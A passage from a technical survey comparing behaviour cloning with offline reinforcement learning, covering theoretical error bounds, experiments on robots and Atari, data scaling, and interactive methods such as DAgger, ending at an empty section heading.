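For problems with a single decision in one of S states, they calculate how the gap to the optimal policy changes along this range. With N records, their pessimistic method has a gap of at most about

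√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The term S/N is the cost of states that the log happens to miss. Nothing else remains when C* is 1, because every record then shows the best action for its state. When C* is above 1, some records show other actions, and the learner has to compare average rewards to find out which action is best. The error in an average shrinks only with √N. For 100 states, the bound is:

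| C* | 10,000 records | 1 million records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1.1 | 0.042 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.010 |

Collecting 100 times as much data lowers the bound by a factor of 100 if the data come from an expert, but by a factor of only about 11 when C* is 2. If there are at least two states, no method can guarantee a better rate at any C*, and the pessimistic method does not need C* as an input. For longer tasks, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the same dependence on N at both ends of the range. For C* just above 1, they only conjecture that pessimism is still the best possible approach.

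### Guarantees for longer tasks

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two methods directly. They assume that the total return cannot exceed 1, as in a task that the agent either completes or fails. H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and N is the number of recorded steps. Their BC policy copies the recorded action frequencies and acts at random in states missing from the log. Their offline RL method is pessimistic in much the same way as Rashidinejad and colleagues'. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds on the gap to the optimal policy are:

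| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| BC | (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N |
| Pessimistic offline RL | √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N |

N steps make up about N/H runs, so SH/N is roughly the number of states divided by the number of runs. This agrees with Foster and colleagues' bound for BC, since log|Π| for a lookup table is proportional to the number of states.

The term (C* − 1)H/2 does not shrink with more data. It is there because BC copies the demonstrator's mistakes, and no number of examples will stop it from doing so. With 100 states and a horizon of 100, the bounds are:

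| C* | BC, 1 million steps | Offline RL, 1 million steps | BC, 100 million steps | Offline RL, 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | above 1 | 0.16 | above 1 | 0.014 |

When C* is 1.01, at most about 1% of the recorded steps differ from what the optimal policy would do, yet BC's bound is much worse than offline RL's. These bounds are for the worst case, in which a single wrong action can ruin a run. If most mistakes are harmless, BC loses far less return.

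On pure expert data, no offline method can guarantee a gap smaller than about SH/N, which BC already achieves. The loss comes only from states missing from the log. The log has no rewards for those states either, so offline RL has no more information about them than BC does. Offline RL can do better than BC only if the task has structure that lets it generalise to the missing states, or if the log includes non-expert data.

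C* can exceed 1 even when the demonstrator is perfect. If a robot starts from different positions in use than in the demonstrations, it will need to visit some states more often than they appear in the log. Kumar and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with an optimal demonstrator. BC did best when the starting positions matched, but offline RL did much better when they differed.

### Critical states

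Kumar and colleagues also argue that offline RL can have an advantage on near-expert data if only a few states are *critical*. A state is critical if few of its actions are almost as good as the best one. A robot crossing a wide hall can take many headings, but only a few will get it through a narrow doorway. The condition fails on a cliff path, where every state is critical.

Suppose a robot crosses the hall in 100 steps, and at each step the demonstrator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a heading that makes the run fail. A perfect clone chooses these headings equally often, so it fails in 9.5% of runs. Offline RL can use the rewards to rule them out, and any of the remaining headings works. At the doorway, both methods have to learn the same precise action.

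The formal result is weaker than this argument suggests. It requires C* to be at most 1 + 1/N and the log to contain every action in every state several times. These conditions conflict if the optimal policy is deterministic, because the limit on C* then allows on average less than one non-optimal action in the whole log. The proof also compares offline RL on tasks with few critical states to a lower bound for BC from a worst-case task. But BC also does better when there are few critical states, since most of its mistakes are then harmless. Rewards could still help with near-expert data in the way the argument describes, but the proof does not establish this.

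### Noisy data instead of expert data

Kumar and colleagues also make the stronger claim that offline RL trained on data from a noisy expert can do better than BC trained on the same amount of data from a perfect one. This is plausible because a noisy expert's data contains both mistakes and recoveries.

Their result depends on a number b that describes the data. Every state-action pair that the optimal policy produces with a frequency of at least b/H must make up at least a share b of the log. The bound on offline RL's gap is then, without logarithmic factors,

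√(H/(bN)) + H/(bN) + √b + C*S/N.

They set b = √H/N and conclude that the gap grows only in proportion to √H, compared with H for BC. But this choice makes bN equal to √H, so the second term becomes H/√H = √H. More data doesn't reduce this term, because N cancels out. The return cannot exceed 1, so no policy can lose more than 1, but the term is already 10 for a horizon of 100. The bound is uninformative at every horizon because √H is never less than 1.

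A larger b can give a meaningful number. With H = 100, a million steps and b = 0.01, the first three terms add up to 0.21. However, b depends on the log, so an engineer cannot simply choose it. A value of 0.01 means that each pair the optimal policy uses more than 0.01% of the time makes up at least 1% of the records, so there can be at most 100 such pairs.

The proof also has a gap. One step produces a term S × b, for pairs that the optimal policy rarely uses and the log may omit, but the final bound leaves this term out. With the term restored, the bound can't support the claim. The bound is below 1 only if H/(bN) is below 1, which requires b to be greater than H/N. But then S × b is greater than SH/N, which is BC's bound on expert data.

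So far, the theory supports only the claim that if both methods learn from the *same* imperfect log and C* is finite, enough data will bring pessimistic offline RL close to the optimal policy, while BC may stay at the demonstrator's level. The broader claim that noisy data can be better than expert data rests on experiments, though a better proof might still establish it.

### Joining parts of different runs

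Another advantage of offline RL on imperfect data is *stitching*, which means it can join good parts of different runs into a route that nobody recorded. Suppose half the runs in a warehouse log go from the loading dock through a corridor to a storeroom, for a reward of 0. The other half go from the office through the same corridor to the charger, for a reward of 1. The robot now has to get from the dock to the charger.

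The BC policy turns towards the charger half the time, so it succeeds in half its attempts. A cloned policy that also took the robot's starting point as input would do worse, because every run from the dock in the data ended in the storeroom. Offline RL assigns the turn towards the charger a value of 1, and bootstrapping passes this value back to the steps between the dock and the corridor. The robot then goes from the dock to the charger every time.

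A simpler way to use rewards is *filtered BC*, which clones only the runs with the highest returns. In the warehouse example, it would keep the runs from the office and discard all the data on how to leave the dock. It works better when the log contains some complete good runs, since dropping the bad ones lowers C*. But it also leaves less data to learn from, with no benefit in return if all the runs were good.

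Giving a BC policy a goal as an input does not solve the problem either. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes such policies as learning to reach goals that appear later in the same recorded run as the starting point, but struggling when no single run connects the two.

One step of policy improvement is sometimes enough for stitching, but it can miss a plan that departs from the recorded behaviour twice, as in the fork-and-door example. Kumar and colleagues prove that further steps raise the return when each step still finds large improvements. On seven Atari games with noisy data, they found that conservative Q-learning (CQL) did significantly better than a one-step method, even though they had used trial runs to tune only the one-step method.

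### CQL against cloning

Kumar and colleagues tested the claim about noisy data on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to open a drawer and grasp an object. In two of them it must first clear an obstacle or close another drawer. A script provided the expert data, and a noisier version of the script, including failed attempts, provided the noisy data. The table shows success rates:

| Task | BC, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
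|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear obstacle, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

The differences between BC on expert data and CQL on noisy data are far too large to be chance, but they combine a change of method with a change of data. Most of the improvement came with the noisy data. Switching from BC to tuned CQL on the same expert data added between 9 and 32 percentage points, and switching from expert to noisy data added another 41 to 62.

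The comparison does not include BC trained on noisy data. Cloning the noisy actions would probably work badly, but Zhang and colleagues found that BC can benefit greatly from noise if the log contains the actions the expert *intended*. Some of CQL's gain may therefore come from recoveries in the data, which BC could also learn from in a well-designed experiment.

On expert data alone, the results were more mixed. The other eight tasks were mazes for a four-legged robot and tasks for a robot hand, with human demonstrations for the hand:

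| Task | BC | Untuned CQL | Tuned CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53.2% | 20.8% | 55.9% |
| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2% | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| Large maze | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Large maze, varied starts | 1.3% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Hammer | 71.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Door | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| Pen | 73.0% | 64.0% | 74.1% |
| Moving a ball | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Untuned CQL did worse than BC on nine of the eleven tasks and better on one. After tuning, CQL did better on eight, while BC still did better in the large maze with ordinary expert data and at opening the door. Several of CQL's leads, including those for the pen and the medium maze, are smaller than the variation between training runs. The clearest gains are on the drawer tasks.

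The researchers tuned CQL without trial runs. When the Q-values became extremely negative, they used dropout in the Q-network to reduce overfitting. When the values looked stable, they used a different technique that let the network fit more detail. For BC, they reported the best checkpoint from training, which favours BC. These choices make CQL's successes more convincing, but they also mean that an engineer who runs CQL with default settings on expert data should expect it to do worse than BC.

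Kumar and colleagues also report that CQL's lead with noisy data grew with the horizon. CQL led by 59 points on the shortest drawer task, which has 40 steps, and by 71 on one with 80. Two similar tasks are too few to establish a trend, and the Atari games they tested, with up to 27,000 steps, differ in too many other ways to show whether the horizon matters.

### Mixed data from training runs

Behaviour cloning does badly when trained on logs of an agent's whole training history, because it copies the agent's unskilled early play and skilled later play equally. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports this for the same Atari logs on which standard Q-learning methods did well.

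Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, compared BC with implicit Q-learning (IQL) on data from 16 simulated walking robots. A single policy had to control all of them, either forwards or backwards. For each robot they recorded a million steps of expert walking, a million steps sampled from its whole training history, and a million steps of which 70% came from early, poor attempts. These are the average returns over five training runs:

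| Data | Direction | BC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Forwards | 63.3 | 63.4 |
| Expert | Backwards | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Training history | Forwards | 49.7 | 54.6 |
| Training history | Backwards | 42.9 | 51.9 |
| 70% poor | Forwards | 30.5 | 36.6 |
| 70% poor | Backwards | 41.4 | 38.7 |

The tie on expert data is unsurprising, because IQL's cloning weights are nearly equal when the recorded actions are about equally good. IQL is clearly ahead on the training histories, where the quality of the actions varies.

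More bad data did not always increase IQL's advantage, since BC outperformed IQL in one of the two comparisons with mostly poor data. Abe and colleagues found that training on different robots pushed the shared policy in conflicting directions, and these conflicts became more common as the share of poor data rose. With IQL, one humanoid's return fell from 54 when it was trained alone to 6 when it was trained with the other robots on the poor forward data. These conflicts come from sharing one network between robots, so they need not arise with a single robot.

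Mixed data can also hurt offline RL in other settings. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested three offline RL methods, including TD3+BC and IQL, with small networks on a simulated humanoid, and found that adding data from other tasks lowered their scores by more than half.

### Human demonstrations

The strongest evidence against offline RL comes from methods trained on demonstrations by people operating robot arms. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained several methods on demonstrations they collected from six operators of varying skill. For the two simplest tasks, they also used data from an RL agent's training history as a comparison. "BC with memory" uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and BCQ is the offline RL method that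 chooses among likely actions.

| Task and data | BC | BC with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, RL agent | 65.3% | 70.7% | 91.3% | 64.0% |
| Move a can, RL agent | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% | 1.3% |
| Move a can, one skilled operator | 95.3% | 100% | 88.7% | 38.0% |
| Fit a nut on a rod, one skilled operator | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Fit a nut on a rod, six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% | 0.7% |
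| Pass a hammer between two arms, six operators | 11.3% | 65.3% | 2.6% | 0% |

BCQ performed best on the RL agent's data but did worse than BC with memory on human data, even when the operators differed in skill and rewards should have been most useful. Memory explains only part of the difference, because BC without memory also matched or beat BCQ on every human dataset in the table.

Mandlekar and colleagues then built a test that should have suited offline RL. For each starting position of the can, the data included one successful human run and one failure. BC had no way to tell them apart, while BCQ and CQL received a reward for success. BC still succeeded 64.0% of the time, compared with 44.7% for BCQ and 6.0% for CQL. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each training run, judged by trials in the simulator, so a badly chosen stopping point does not explain the low scores.

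Better tuning might have helped, as it did for Kumar and colleagues. But on their human demonstrations for the robot hand, even tuned CQL performed only about as well as BC, so tuning alone probably would not reverse these results.

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, hypothesise that human demonstrations follow narrow paths, depend on earlier events and include several distinct strategies, while scripted demonstrations usually get their variety from random noise. If so, human data contains few of the slightly different actions that a Q-function needs for comparison. This would also explain why CQL did so well on data from noisy scripts.

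Park and Levine wrote scripts that imitate these human properties and trained cloned policies on an unlimited stream of new data. On two tasks, policies that chose a new action at every step almost always failed, while those that carried out 25 actions at a time did much better. Offline RL methods that choose one action at a time could have the same weakness, but Park and Levine did not test any.

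Good robot demonstrations are also often easy to get. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) argues that offline RL is better suited to large datasets of uneven quality than to robot data, where people can collect successful runs and discard the rest.

### More expressive cloned policies

Some comparisons make offline RL look better than it is because they use a cloned policy that can only output an average action, and its failures are mistaken for a weakness of imitation. Zihan Ding's 2026 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, used diffusion policies and consistency policies, which are faster because they need fewer steps to produce an action. With either, plain behaviour cloning scored about as well as many offline RL methods on the D4RL benchmark, without using rewards.

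This doesn't remove the theoretical limit on BC, since a more expressive policy also copies mistakes more faithfully. But it shows that a comparison is fair only if both methods use equally capable networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends BC as the first baseline for any offline RL study. If offline RL can't beat BC, the log may contain too little information for improvement, or the Q-function may be overfitting.

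### Environments that are not in the log

Most of these tests ran the agent in the environment that produced its data. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in new environments. All the offline methods did worse there than agents trained online, but BC did better than offline RL.

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found instead that offline RL generalised better than BC overall, especially when the data were of mixed quality. They trained teams of agents on several tasks at once, such as fetching shelves in different simulated warehouses, and tested them on layouts and team sizes that were not in the data. BC and two offline RL methods used the same network, so the main difference was the training loss. However,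 in a foraging game where most of the data came from near-optimal play, CQL got worse as the researchers added training tasks. They suspect that the data were too narrow for it.

The two studies used different environments and methods, so data quality is only one possible reason for the disagreement. Hidaoui and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint by its performance during training, which would not be possible in a strictly offline setting.

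In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park (2024) found that offline RL often falls short because the policy generalises badly to states outside the data, even when it acts well in familiar ones. A better Q-function may therefore not be what offline RL needs most in those unfamiliar states. Changing how the policy is extracted from the Q-function often improved results substantially, as did training on lower-quality data that covered more states.

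## What more recorded data fixes

Engineers can add to a log by recording more runs of the same kind or by recording different runs, for example in new places or from less careful drivers. If a situation comes up in a fraction p of runs, N runs contain it about N × p times. More runs of the same kind raise N, but they will never include a situation whose p is zero. Recording different runs raises p for situations that were rare or absent.

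### Expert runs and unseen states

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) worked out how fast BC's error falls as the number of expert runs grows. They assume S states, a deterministic expert, and a learner that keeps a separate rule for each step. At each step, the cloned policy copies the expert in every state that the log contains for that step, so it can make mistakes only in states missing from the log.

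Suppose the expert reaches some state at a given step with probability p. All N runs miss that state with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so on average it adds at most

p × (1 − p)ᴺ

to the mistake rate at that step. With 1,000 runs, this is practically zero for p = 0.1, because the log almost certainly includes the state. It is also tiny, about 0.00001, for p = 0.00001, because the expert hardly ever goes there. The worst case is a p of about 0.001, which adds 0.00037. In general no state adds more than 0.37/N, so the mistake rate ε is at most about 0.37 × S/N. The H²ε bound then limits the gap to the expert to a multiple of SH²/N.

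No method can guarantee a better rate from expert runs alone. The factor H² is consistent with the results of Foster and colleagues, since log|Π| is proportional to SH when each step has its own rule. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 example shows how much a policy with a given mistake rate can lose, but it did not establish this limit on the rate, because BC solves that task perfectly after a single recorded run.

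If the expert varies its actions, the bound grows only by a factor of log N. This is compatible with the slower rate that Foster and colleagues proved for such experts, because Rajaraman and colleagues average the gap over all the logs the learner might have received. A policy that copies the recorded frequencies does better than the expert with some logs and worse with others. These differences largely cancel in the average, but not for an engineer who has only one log.

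Part of BC's error comes from not knowing where actions lead. If the learner also knows the transition probabilities, as it would with a perfect simulator, the bound falls to SH^(3/2)/N for a deterministic expert. With 50 states, 100 steps and 100,000 runs, that is 0.5 instead of 5, ignoring constants, out of a possible return of 100. A method called MIMIC-MD achieves this bound by copying the expert in the states that appear in one half of the runs. For runs that leave those states, it uses the simulator to choose actions that reproduce the frequencies of states and actions in the other half.

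More expert runs make a cloned policy's first mistake rarer, but they seldom show how to recover from it. Suppose an expert ends up half over the lane marking in one drive in 100,000. About 300,000 drives would have to be recorded for a 95% chance of capturing at least one such case. A cloned policy that makes this mistake in one drive in 100 would make it about 3,000 times in 300,000 drives.

### Robots in new rooms

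A robot can also meet unfamiliar states without making a mistake, for example when it is moved to a different kitchen. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how well various kinds of additional data prepare a cloned policy for such changes. The researchers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

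The researchers trained policies on 1 to 32 environments, each with its own object, and tested them in eight new environments with new objects. Human testers scored each trial up to a maximum of 1. The gap between the score and 1 shrank roughly as a power of the number of environment-object pairs. Scores stopped improving after about 50 demonstrations per pair, or about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations in total for 8, 16 and 32 pairs. The researchers then collected data this way for folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new environments.

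Removing the remaining failures takes much more data. By the fitted curve, a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs, about 37 times as many as the 32 that gave 0.93. The true number may be higher, because the formula assumes that enough data would remove all error. The researchers had only six points per curve, too few to estimate how much error would remain. The figure of 50 demonstrations may not apply to harder tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (2026), which studies high-precision manipulation, treats breadth and depth of data as largely separate needs.

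Newer datasets are much larger. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) uses over 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held devices, because remote-controlled robots are expensive and mostly record a narrow range of settings. The survey *Physical AI* lists a Generalist AI dataset of more than 270,000 hours. Prediction error on it fell as a power law in the amount of data, although small models stopped improving. The survey also warns that successive moments in a robot's run are so similar that much of a dataset is effectively repeated.

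Many of these curves track prediction error on held-out recordings, which is a poor predictor of success. The 2024 study found that the two often did not correlate. In *Mind to Hand* (2025), the error followed a predictable curve as the data grew, but policies trained without varied images did badly when lighting and viewpoint changed. None of these studies tested separately whether more environments also help a robot recover from its own mistakes.

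### Noise during the demonstration

As in continuous control, adding noise to the expert's commands while recording the intended actions can put recoveries in the log. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, introduced a method of the same name that sets the amount of noise by imitating the errors that the cloned policy is likely to make:

1. Collect some demonstrations and train a policy on them.
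2. Compare the policy's actions with the expert's on held-out demonstrations.
3. Give the noise the same average squared size as these errors, and the same pattern across the robot's joints.
4. Scale the noise to the error expected of the final policy, collect more demonstrations and train again.

If the policy's steering is typically off by 2 degrees, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees before scaling. Tripling the variance raises the standard deviation to about 3.5 degrees.

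On four simulated walking and running robots, DART did as well as DAgger, while plain BC did worse on two. During data collection on the humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies DAgger ran received over 80% less reward than the expert. Untuned noise of equal strength in every direction worked badly.

Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a real robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other groceries. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. BC succeeded in 49% of trials. DART succeeded in 79% with noise at three times the measured variance and in 72% at six times, possibly because the stronger noise made it harder to demonstrate well. All the policies learned from 40 demonstrations, so the gain came from the kind of data. Noise offers no advantage if the policy can match the expert exactly and has enough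 data to do so.

### Records from weaker policies

Logs from less skilled drivers also contain recoveries, because these drivers get into trouble more often. BC trained on these logs would copy the bad driving as well as the recoveries. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) uses such logs only to learn where actions lead. Its method, MILO, needs no rewards and works in three stages.

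First, it trains several networks on the weaker policy's data to predict the next state. Next, it defines a penalty b(s, a) equal to the largest disagreement between their predictions, which tends to be high where the data are thin. Finally, it runs the learner inside the learned model and trains it to keep the following quantity low:

max over f of [average of f(s, a) + b(s, a) on the learner's runs − average of f(s, a) in the expert's records].

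The function f is the score that best separates the learner's behaviour from the expert's, so the learner has to visit states and take actions similar to the expert's. The method also adds a cloning term on the expert's records. Because the learner practises in the model, it sees the results of its own mistakes and can learn to return to the expert's route.

The guarantee requires the weaker policy's data to cover only the states and actions that the expert uses. With enough such data, the gap to the expert is at most proportional to H/√n, where n is the number of expert state-action pairs. Chang and colleagues contrast this with an older bound for BC that grows with H². The later result of Foster and colleagues removes much of this difference for deterministic experts, so the better evidence for MILO is experimental.

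In five simulated tasks, MILO received a million transitions from policies that earned 25% to 66% of the expert's return, along with very few expert pairs, only 100 for the humanoid. It outperformed BC in all five. The researchers then replaced the weaker policy's data with data from a policy about half as good, and with data from random actions. The scores are shares of the expert's return:

| Task | Original data | Policy half as good | Random actions |
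|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The number of records was similar throughout, so the drop shows how much the results depend on where the records came from. A robot that moves at random never builds up speed, so even a million records of it contain little information about running. The tests favoured MILO in one respect, because the researchers picked scattered expert state-action pairs to make cloning hard. BC can imitate the expert in these tasks from a single complete run.

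### Varied Atari logs

Varied data can also make up for the lack of safeguards in ordinary Q-learning. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* used everything that DQN agents had recorded while learning 60 Atari games. Standard methods trained only on these logs outperformed the fully trained DQN agent. The result mattered at the time because other tests had suggested that such methods fail offline.

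The size of the logs, 50 million steps per game, was probably not the main reason for the good results. A random tenth of the data, or 5 million steps, was still enough to match DQN in most of the games tested, though a hundredth was far too little. That tenth was half as many steps as in the log of a single partly trained agent on which many of the same methods had failed. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that variety in the data matters more than volume.

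### Data for values and data for the policy

Offline RL uses a log twice, first to learn values and then to extract a policy. Park's 2024 study varied the amount of data for each stage separately, across 15,488 training runs in eight simulated environments. It used only methods that finish learning values before extracting a policy, so that a bad policy could not distort the values.

The study compared three kinds of policy extraction: IQL's weighted cloning, maximising Q with a cloning term as in TD3+BC, and taking the best of several actions sampled from a cloned policy, much as BCQ does. These are some of the average scores over all amounts of data:

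| Task and method of learning values | Weighted cloning | Maximising Q with a cloning term | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, exploratory data, one-step | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Kitchen tasks, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Large maze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large maze, one-step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the walker, changing the extraction method doubled the score, while changing how the values were learned made almost no difference. But in the large maze, no extraction method worked without IQL's values. Maximising Q with a cloning term did better than weighted cloning, or about as well, in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and value method. It was no worse even in the large maze, so the cloning term is probably not the main reason TD3+BC fails in such mazes.

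With weighted cloning, the score always depended on the amount of policy data, and more value data often added little. One reason is that the weights are exponential, so a record with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². A few records can therefore dominate, and the policy overfits to them. Another reason is that weighted cloning can only blend recorded actions, even if the Q-function correctly rates a slightly different action higher. An engineer who sees offline RL performance level off might therefore collect more data when a different extraction method would help more.

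### Errors in the states the policy visits

The same study also tested where the policy's errors occur. It used a separately trained expert as a stand-in for the optimal policy and measured the squared difference between the expert's actions and the learned policy's in three sets of states: training states, held-out states from the same log, and states the learned policy visited when it ran. It then tracked all three errors while IQL agents continued learning through interaction in six tasks.

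In many of the tasks, only the error in states the agent visited fell. The other two errors often stayed completely flat, even as performance improved. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of the agent's return. Offline RL therefore suffers from covariate shift too.

A flat error can still be large, and the measure can mislead when several different actions are equally good. But a second test supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained two cloned policies in a maze, one on the robot's ordinary coordinates and one on a reversible transformation of them, so both had the same information. One policy had a much lower error in the states it visited and performed far better. Their training and held-out errors were nearly identical, so an engineer with only the log could not have used those errors to tell the policies apart.

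The Q-function sometimes generalises better than the policy. Shifting each action slightly in the direction that raised its estimated value, while the agent was running, improved results in many tasks without new data or training. This method relies on the Q-function being right in unfamiliar states, where overestimation is most likely.

### Cleaner or wider data

Data with wider coverage usually contain more bad actions, so an engineer may have to choose between quality and coverage. Park and colleagues recorded experts with different amounts of noise in their actions, in a maze and a pen-turning task. Offline RL generally did better with noisier data, particularly when it maximised Q directly. The researchers recommend prioritising coverage over quality, especially around the states a good policy is likely to visit. Unlike DART's logs, their datasets contain the noisy actions themselves,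 so the learner needs values to tell which ones to avoid.

In theory, a pessimistic method can handle a lot of irrelevant data. If an engineer adds nine unrelated records for every useful one, N becomes ten times larger and C* at most ten times larger, so the ratio C*/N in the method's guarantees does not increase. The exception is a log that contained only expert data, because the learner loses the advantage of every recorded action being good. In practice, irrelevant data harms neural networks more than the theory suggests, as the humanoid tests with data from other tasks showed.

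### What remains with unlimited data

An endless log from one source would give the exact frequency of everything that source does. Some errors would remain because different tasks can produce the same frequencies, and others because the learning method does not use the information well.

| Remaining error | Why more of the same data does not remove it | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong guesses about states and actions the source never produces | Tasks that differ only there have identical logs | Records that include them |
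| Bias from hidden causes | Different causes can produce identical logs | Recording the cause |
| Mistakes that BC copies from the demonstrator | BC aims to match the recorded behaviour | Using rewards or removing bad runs |
| No available policy matches the expert | The best available policy still makes mistakes | A more capable network or more inputs |
| A cloning term or penalty holds back good actions | Its strength does not depend on the number of records | Weakening it as data grow |
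| Value errors over long horizons | Small errors at each step still add up, and standard methods levelled off even with a billion transitions | Targets that span more steps |

Other errors would disappear eventually, but only with an impractical amount of data, as when small deviations grow exponentially in continuous control.

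## What acting in the environment fixes

The fastest way to collect data on the states that follow a cloned policy's mistakes is to run the policy in the environment. Training by behaviour cloning (BC) also requires the actions the expert would have taken in those states. A value learner needs only the rewards that follow its own actions, which show which of its estimates were too high.

### DAgger

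Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in 2011. It starts from ordinary demonstrations and a policy cloned from them, then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
3. Add these pairs to all the data collected so far.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection.

The policy steers and the expert only labels the states the policy reaches, so the data include the states that the policy's mistakes lead to, along with the correct action in each. In the lane-keeping example, demonstrations down the exact centre of the lane did not rule out a policy that steers the wrong way. One drive that drifts off centre does, because the expert labels an offset of x with −0.4x and no other linear policy fits.

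Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the game Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. The planner always jumps well before an obstacle, so a cloned Mario that walked right up to one often got stuck there. More demonstrations did not help. Under DAgger, Mario got stuck in the same places, but the planner labelled those states and later policies learned to get free.

In Bagnell's kart-racing game, more demonstrations did not keep a cloned policy on the track. With DAgger, a person labelled one lap per round, and the policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never after 15. Both policies were linear functions of the screen image. A linear policy could therefore stay on the track, even if it could not match the human player exactly, and the cloned policy fell off because it lacked the right training data.

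### The no-regret argument

Handing control from the expert to the policy one step at a time gave the bound

performance gap to the expert ≤ u × H × ε′,

where u is recoverability and ε′ is the policy's mistake rate in its own states. But every newly trained policy visits new states, so a low error on the old ones does not guarantee a low ε′. Ross and colleagues close this hole with a result from online learning.

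In round i the learner commits to a policy πᵢ. It then receives a loss ℓᵢ(π), the mistake rate of any policy π in the states that πᵢ visited. A learning rule has *no regret* if, over N rounds,

average of ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ lowest average of ℓᵢ(π) for any single policy π + γ_N,

and γ_N shrinks to zero as N grows. On the left, each policy is in its own states, so this is the average of ε′ over all the policies. The first term on the right, ε_N, is the error of the best single policy on everything collected. At least one of the N policies does no worse than their average, so its gap is at most

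u × H × (ε_N + γ_N).

Retraining on all the data is a no-regret rule if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. γ_N is then about 1/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. With H = 100, u = 1 and ε_N = 0.001, the bound is 1.1 after 100 rounds and 0.2 after 1,000. The H²ε bound for BC with the same mistake rate in the expert's states is 10.

Neural network losses are not convex, so the theorem does not cover them directly. The theorem also applies to the best of the N policies or to one picked at random, but not necessarily to the last. Finally, ε_N is small only if some available policy can match the expert in all the states that any of the policies visited, including the unusual ones that poor early policies reached. A network too small to copy the expert cannot do this.

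### The price of a label

In general, interaction cannot reduce the number of runs an imitator needs when the expert labels every state in them. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their variant of DAgger, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one random state from the run, asks for one label and updates the policy. If the expert is deterministic and in the policy class, the gap after N labels is at most about

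u × H × log|Π| / N.

The same number of state-action pairs from ordinary demonstrations makes up only N/H runs, so BC's bound is R × H × log|Π| / N, where R is the range of the total reward. If an interactive label costs C times as much as a recorded pair, STAGGER has the better guarantee as long as C is well below R/u. With R = 100 and u = 1, a label that costs 20 times as much is still worth buying. If one mistake can lose the whole return, u equals R and the advantage disappears.

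STAGGER saves the expert's time but not the robot's. It runs a whole episode for every label, so with u = 1 and R = H its bound requires about as many episodes as BC's requires demonstrations.

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots with 1,000-step tasks. It matched or beat behaviour cloning on several of them with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier ones. The experts were trained networks, which can label any state instantly and consistently, so the tests do not measure how well people label states.

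### People who take over

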